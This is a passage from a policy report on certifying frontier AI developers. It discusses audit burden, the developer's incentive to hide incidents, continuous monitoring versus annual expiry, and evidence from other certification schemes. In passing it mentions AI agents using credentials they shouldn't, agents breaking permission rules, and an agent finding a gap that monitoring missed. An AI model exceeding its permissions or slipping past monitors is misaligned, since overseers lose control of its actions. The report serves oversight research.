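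Later years could take less work. In ISO schemes, a recertification audit usually takes about two-thirds as long as the first audit because the auditor already knows the company. If the same held at Alder, the second year's full audit would take about 173 person-weeks and the whole cycle about 253, slightly less than the first full audit alone. Birch, with fewer models and agents, would need much less work.

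Sigman estimates that a first AIUC-1 certification takes around four to eight weeks. The certification covers particular agents, not the company that trained the underlying model, so the estimate is a poor guide to how long a frontier audit would take.

Gomez and colleagues warn that frequent audits create friction for development and safety teams. A security engineer may have to explain the same log to the release reviewers in January, the testers in March and the incident team in April. This takes time away from security work, and after a while she may start giving answers meant to end the meeting quickly. A shared store of evidence would help, provided each team could still ask for more.

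An auditor who finds no fault in a filter three times running may expect the fourth test to go the same way and put less effort into it. Changing some of the tests and staff each quarter should help, and so should occasionally planting a fault.

The more serious problem is that each report can cost the developer money, so it has a reason to stay silent. It gains financially by hiding an event when

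cost of reporting > chance of discovery × penalty for hiding it

Suppose the three-week suspension of its agents costs Alder $10 million a week. Reporting the April incident then costs $30 million. If outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering the incident anyway, the penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $150 million to make hiding it more expensive, on average, than reporting it. If the auditor could suspend only agents with similar credentials, at a total cost to Alder of $5 million, a penalty above $25 million would be enough.

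This is a good reason to keep suspensions narrow and reviews fast, but it doesn't justify leaving a broken minimum control certified to encourage honest reporting. Raising the chance of discovery is safer, and the auditor can do that by reading access logs and computing records without waiting for a report. Employees also need a protected way to tell the auditor about an unreported event.

A deadline for the auditor would also limit the burden of reporting, but a late review shouldn't count as a pass. Otherwise, a developer could gain approval by sending documents slowly. If the auditor caused the delay, the certification body could refund part of the fee.

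### Moving to a new control list

When the scheme owner revises the list, developers need time to comply and auditors need time to learn the new tests. The current edition of ISO/IEC 27001 came out in October 2022, and companies had a generous three years, until 31 October 2025, to replace certificates issued under the old one. But from May 2024, certification bodies had to use the new edition for first-time and renewal audits, which prevented a rush to renew under the old one.

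CMMC's rules name a particular edition of the underlying security standard, Revision 2. NIST published Revision 3 in May 2024, but contractors must still meet the older requirements until the Department of Defense changes its rules. This gives contractors stability, but it also holds them to a superseded standard.

The simplest rule is to apply the new list when each developer next renews. By the same calculation as for broken controls, a developer would follow the old list for an average of 6 months with a one-year certificate and 18 months with a three-year one. Six months is tolerable for most changes but too long when an incident has just shown that a control doesn't work.

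A frontier scheme could set the deadline for meeting a changed requirement by the kind of change. Developers might have 30 days for an emergency amendment, three months for a new minimum control, and until their next full audit for everything else. A developer that couldn't meet an emergency deadline could keep its certificate by stopping the risky activity, such as by taking its agents offline until it had built the new safeguard. Each certificate would have to name the edition of the control list used, so that buyers could tell when developers had been assessed against different requirements.

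A list that changes every quarter, like AIUC-1, could go through four editions during a one-year certificate. Auditors would have trouble keeping their tests consistent, and developers might spend more time mapping old requirements to new ones than improving controls. It would be better to publish ordinary revisions once or twice a year and reserve the emergency route for urgent changes.

### Whether continuous monitoring could replace expiry dates

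If software can check a control every hour, a yearly expiry date may look outdated. The average time before anyone notices a failure would fall to half an hour. The certificate could then stay valid as long as the checks kept passing, and Alder would avoid most of the work of renewal.

Monitoring already suits controls that leave a digital record, such as approvals for weight transfers and the credentials of internal agents. Brundage and colleagues want automated monitoring for fast-changing parts, such as configurations and the behaviour of a model's customer interface, but would keep periodic deep assessments for governance and safety culture.

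False alarms are a practical problem. Suppose software runs 200 checks on Alder every hour, or about 1.75 million a year, and each check has a one in ten thousand chance of a false alarm. That produces about 175 false alarms a year. If the controls fail four times that year, only about 2% of the alerts are real, and staff may learn to dismiss them. Requiring a problem to persist for two or three checks before it raises an alert would remove many false alarms but delay alerts by a few hours.

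More fundamentally, monitoring covers only what someone thought to measure when setting it up, so it could miss a gap like the one OpenAI's agent found in September. It also can't show whether a new model has abilities nobody has tested for. An annual audit lets someone look at the whole company again and change what the software measures.

A fixed term also means that a certificate lapses unless the auditor is satisfied enough to renew it. If it depended only on monitoring, it would continue until someone decided to stop it, and that person would probably work for a firm that Alder pays. As monitoring improves, it can replace many of the quarterly tests, but the certificate should still expire every year.

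## What certification has achieved in other industries

On the invented figures for Alder, certification takes about 340 person-weeks of specialist work in its first year. The value of that work depends on whether certification makes organisations safer, and there is some evidence on this from other industries.

A buyer wants to know whether certified firms are safer than others, for whatever reason, while a government considering compulsory certification needs to know whether certification made them safer. The answers can differ because firms choose whether to apply. Careful firms may apply more readily because they can pass with little extra work, and certified firms would then be safer than others even if the scheme changed nothing. Or weak firms may want certification more because they have no other way to win customers' trust. In that case, a scheme could make every applicant safer and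 its members could still be less safe than the average firm.

Comparing firms with their own past doesn't always solve this. Levine's 2012 testimony to the US Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, gives a hypothetical example based on a federal scheme that recognises safe workplaces. In the example, 100 firms with average injury rates adopt the scheme's methods, which have no effect. Two years later, some of the firms have fewer injuries by chance, and only those firms qualify to join. The scheme's members then have low injury rates and a record of improvement, neither of which its methods caused.

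### Trust seals and safety certificates

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for selection among websites that displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer. He took about half a million of the most visited sites and looked them up in SiteAdvisor, an automated service that tested how sites behaved. SiteAdvisor gave a fresh email address to each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. (Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.)

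| | Sites in the sample | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| Seal from BBBOnLine, a competitor | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman found TRUSTe's seal on 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew these rates should have trusted a site slightly less for having it. The result held after adjusting for the popularity and type of site, and also among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail an automated test.

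TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' descriptions of themselves and on complaints from users. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It also charged each certified site up to $7,999 a year.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion when an early version of the study appeared. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a scheme can improve its applicants and still attract bad ones. A better objection is that TRUSTe's rules didn't cover some of what SiteAdvisor measured. For example, a site could send hundreds of emails a week and still comply. Edelman answers that users treat a seal as a general sign of good conduct, and Desai expects buyers of AI certificates to misread them in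 the same way.

The seal also became less reliable over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. Edelman judged past members by their later behaviour, so the early figures are rough. He suggests that reputable founders gave the seal a good name, which less reputable sites could then exploit. A scheme that begins with the three best-known AI developers could also become less reliable if it admits later applicants on easier terms.

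BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members did better than average, although only three of them were bad sites, so the difference could be chance. This stricter scheme was probably the better one, but few sites chose it. When Edelman studied it, it had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog. It then closed to new applicants.

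OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) found that American workplaces with fewer injuries than comparable ones were more likely to get certified, so certification could help buyers identify safer workplaces. The researchers then matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones, compared how their injuries changed, and estimated that certification itself cut injury cases by 20%.

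This research is the most encouraging evidence for a certificate that firms choose to buy, but BSI, the British Standards Institution, which sells certificates, overstates it by saying it was able to "conclusively prove" that the standard works. Matching can only allow for recorded differences. If a firm gets certified just as a new manager starts taking safety seriously, the certificate could look effective when the manager caused the improvement.

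### Cyber Essentials and the insurance figures

The British government says that Cyber Essentials, its basic security certification scheme, reduces insurance claims. The National Cyber Security Centre, which runs the scheme with the science department, reported that in 2022 certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy. A minister's 2024 speech, the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, presented a later figure of 92% as proof that the scheme works. The *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* from IASME, the company that delivers the scheme, also used the 92% figure. A 2026 UK government press release gave the same figure for "last year", so it may be an old number.

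Everyone who published these figures has an interest in the scheme's success. Their wording also differs. The speech described certified organisations as 92% "less likely" to claim, while IASME and the press release referred to 92% "fewer" claims. Suppose that 1,000 certified firms make 10 claims and 10,000 uncertified firms make 125. The certified firms make 92% fewer claims, but their claim rate is only 20% lower (1% against 1.25%). Readers need the number of policies in each group to interpret the percentage.

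Even a correct comparison of claim rates wouldn't account for selection. For example, careful firms might have a 1% chance of claiming each year and careless firms a 10% chance, whether or not they are certified. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of uncertified firms are, the claim rates would be 1.9% for certified firms and 8.2% for uncertified firms. Certified firms would then be 77% less likely to claim, purely because of which firms applied.

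The government also commissioned Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. It asked about opinions and behaviour rather than measuring attacks, partly because organisations under-report them. Of the certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. But uncertified organisations were about as confident in their own security, so confidence seems a poor guide to safety.

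Certificate holders also said they would probably have adopted the controls anyway. Their average ratings for the five controls were between 8.4 and 9.2 on a scale where 10 meant full adoption without the scheme. If they were right, certification added little. Pye Tait Consulting suspect that some overestimated how likely they were to adopt the controls unprompted, which is plausible, but the survey can't show whether they did.

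The evidence for the controls themselves is better. Pye Tait Consulting cite a 2015 study which found that the five controls dealt with 99% of 200 weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet. A 2019 study of 20 small and medium-sized companies found 137 weaknesses, of which the controls fully dealt with 69% and partly with another 29%. These results show how well the controls work when firms apply them, and a certificate improves on that only if it makes firms apply them more reliably.

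IASME also quote the wealth manager St James's Place, which requires the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, across its network and reports about 80% fewer incidents. Requiring certification of everyone removes much of the selection problem, but the figure is one company's own report, and the company may have made other improvements at the same time.

A more convincing study could use government contracts, since 35% of certificate holders said they first got certified mainly because a contract required it. Researchers could compare insurance claims from firms that had to get certified with claims from similar firms whose contracts fell just outside the rule. National attack figures won't help much. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* notes that attacks were at record highs when the government celebrated the scheme, but that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations had a certificate.

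### Inspections chosen by lottery

California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random, which removes most of the selection bias in comparing inspected workplaces with others. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen, matched by industry, region and, as closely as possible, size.

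The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than the comparison group (95% confidence interval about 2% to 16%) and 26% lower injury costs (about 8% to 40%). Both intervals are converted from the logarithmic scale that the paper appears to use. The improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers found no harm to jobs, sales or credit ratings, and 4.4% of inspected firms closed during the study, compared with 5.6% of the others.

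The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than firms' own injury logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after the federal safety agency fined a few of them heavily for poor records. A researcher relying on the logs could have mistaken better reporting for an increase in injuries caused by inspections.

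In the California study, the researchers didn't have the original list from which the agency made its random selections, so they had to build the comparison group themselves. The U.S. Department of Labor therefore rates the study's causal evidence as moderate.

The same three researchers later studied a federal lottery covering 13,251 workplaces, this time with a properly random comparison group. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that selection for inspection led to a 3% reduction in injuries serious enough to keep people off work. The p-value was 0.07, so the difference could fairly easily be due to chance. Only about 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected, and some of the others were inspected in later years, so the estimate probably understates the effect of a visit. Even so, inspections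 seem to help modestly, and the 9.4% from California may be at the high end.

These inspections differ from certification in ways that probably matter. The employer didn't apply, couldn't choose the inspector and wasn't a customer the agency could lose. An employer that ignored a violation also risked a fine, not just the loss of a selling point. The Gujarat experiment changed some of the same conditions for pollution auditors and had a larger effect on their honesty.

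Levine mentions three ways an inspection could reduce injuries: the firm corrects a violation, the inspector passes on useful information, or the visit makes people think more about safety. A hired auditor's visit could also have the last two effects. The study can't separate them from the effect of enforcement, so it doesn't prove that certificates are useless without penalties. But Levine's testimony gives some reason to doubt that such certificates work. He cites evaluations of two voluntary environmental programmes, one in the chemical industry and one at ski resorts, that found no evidence of better environmental performance.

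### What went wrong at Target

In September 2013, the American retailer Target was certified as compliant with the payment card industry's security standard. Its finance chief testified to the Senate that the company had met about 300 requirements (Mulligan, 2014, *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches*). Intruders entered its network on 12 November and stole details of about 40 million payment cards and personal data on up to 70 million people. Target didn't know until the Justice Department contacted it on 12 December. The Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* puts the reported cost at $248 million.

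A certified company can suffer a breach because the standard was weak, the audit was poor, or something went wrong after the audit. The best public account of one such breach is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which committee staff compiled from press reports and expert analyses before Target had finished its own investigation.

Some evidence suggests that the standard had a gap. The intruders had stolen a login from a refrigeration contractor that used Target's network for billing and contracts. The standard required a second proof of identity for remote access to payment networks, but the billing system was not technically part of one. A former manager said Target rarely asked such contractors for a second proof. The company may therefore have broken no rule at the point where the attack began.

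The audit may also have been poor. The intruders got from the edge of the network to the cash registers, so Target had apparently not isolated its payment systems well, and that weakness probably existed in September. An assessor who tried to cross the same boundary might have found it. But Digital Transactions reports that Mulligan gave no details of the audit when he testified to another Senate committee, and nobody can judge whether the work was careless without knowing what the assessor tested.

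The strongest evidence is for a failure after the audit. Security software raised urgent alerts on 30 November and again in early December as the attackers installed and updated the program that sent the data out. Target's staff didn't act on the alerts and had not let the software delete the program automatically. Mulligan confirms that the company's security staff evaluated some signs of the intrusion, and explains that they had a few hundred events a day to review, filtered from more than a billion.

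Target did not necessarily change its practices after September. Its staff may have been dismissing alerts all year, in which case a good test of operating effectiveness, such as a staged false alarm, would have exposed the problem.

Digital Transactions lists Target among several companies that reported a breach within a year of passing the payment-card audit. These cases show that passing the audit doesn't rule out a breach. They don't show whether the standard reduces breaches, because the list omits certified companies that had no breach and uncertified companies that had one.

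### How far this carries over to frontier AI

The first obstacle is the number of firms. Suppose half of 15 developers are certified, the uncertified ones have five serious incidents each per year, and certification multiplies the rate by r. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of incidents needed among uncertified developers is roughly

7.85 × (1 + 1/r) / (ln r)²

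If certification cuts incidents by 20%, r is 0.8 and the study needs about 355 incidents, which would take more than nine years to accumulate. If certification halves them, the study needs 49 incidents and takes about 16 months. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume that incidents are independent and that the developers are otherwise alike. With 15 firms, one reckless developer could decide the result. A 20% reduction, the effect estimated for OHSAS 18001, would be almost impossible to detect.

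Cybersecurity researchers have many incidents to study. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* found that 43% of British businesses had identified a breach or attack. There have been no AI catastrophes to count, so a frontier AI certification scheme could be judged only on smaller failures, such as an agent using a credential it shouldn't. A control that prevents many of these failures might still do little to prevent a catastrophe.

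Workplace hazards also don't adapt to safeguards, whereas attackers and capable models can. Cyber Essentials is explicitly limited to common, unsophisticated attacks, so the evidence on it is useful for a developer's office network but much less so for protecting model weights against a foreign intelligence agency. The California result is most relevant to controls that fail through carelessness, such as the two-person rule. It supports outside checks with consequences, but there is no reason to expect a 9.4% improvement in AI safety.

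*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) examined 211 certified American manufacturers and found larger gains, including in safety, where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part quickly affects others. This is encouraging for AI certification, because a developer with thousands of agents changing shared code fits that description. But the result may not carry over, because these manufacturers chose to get certified and factories have decades of experience in managing accidents.

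Edelman's finding needs the least adaptation to apply to AI, because it depends on easy entry and weak checks, which could occur in any industry. Compulsory certification, such as the audits Illinois will require, would remove the selection problem among the developers it covers. It would also remove the uncertified comparison group, so researchers would have to compare developers before and after the rule, while the models were changing quickly.

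Reported factory injuries doubled, and something similar could happen with AI. A certified developer with better monitors may record more incidents than a careless rival, and so appear more dangerous.

### What to record from the first day

Much of the evidence missing from these cases would have been easy to collect at the time but is hard to reconstruct now. A scheme owner could require the following records from the start.

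| Record | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|
| The state of each control before the developer starts preparing for certification | Crediting the scheme with safeguards that already existed |
| Every application, failure and withdrawal, and which developers never applied | Comparing only the firms that succeeded |
| Incidents and blocked attempts under common definitions, with the number of requests, agent tasks or weight transfers | Mistaking a smaller business for a safer one |
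| Harm reported by victims, insurers and other outsiders | Mistaking better monitoring for more incidents |
| What each auditor tested, the sample, the hours spent and the results | Being unable to tell a poor audit from a weak standard |
| The date of every change to a control, model or control list | Blaming an audit for a later change |

Comparing certified with uncertified developers requires comparable data from both. Uncertified developers have little reason to volunteer theirs, so this probably needs a law or a condition in government contracts. The scheme owner should also give the records to researchers who don't work for it, and publish which main outcomes will be measured and how they will be analysed before anyone sees the results, as was done publicly for the federal inspection trial.

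A scheme can also run its own lottery to measure the effect of surprise tests. Randomising 15 developers would give a very small sample, but each developer has many teams and systems. Suppose 40 teams at Alder run internal agents. The auditor could draw 20 by lot for surprise tests in the first half of the year and test the rest in the second. The auditor could then check access logs to see whether agents in the first 20 teams broke fewer permission rules in the months after their tests than agents in the teams still waiting. Teams talk to each other, which would make any difference harder to detect, and the experiment would measure the effect of the tests, not of the whole certificate. If repeated at several developers, it could still show within a year or two whether surprise tests change how staff manage their agents.
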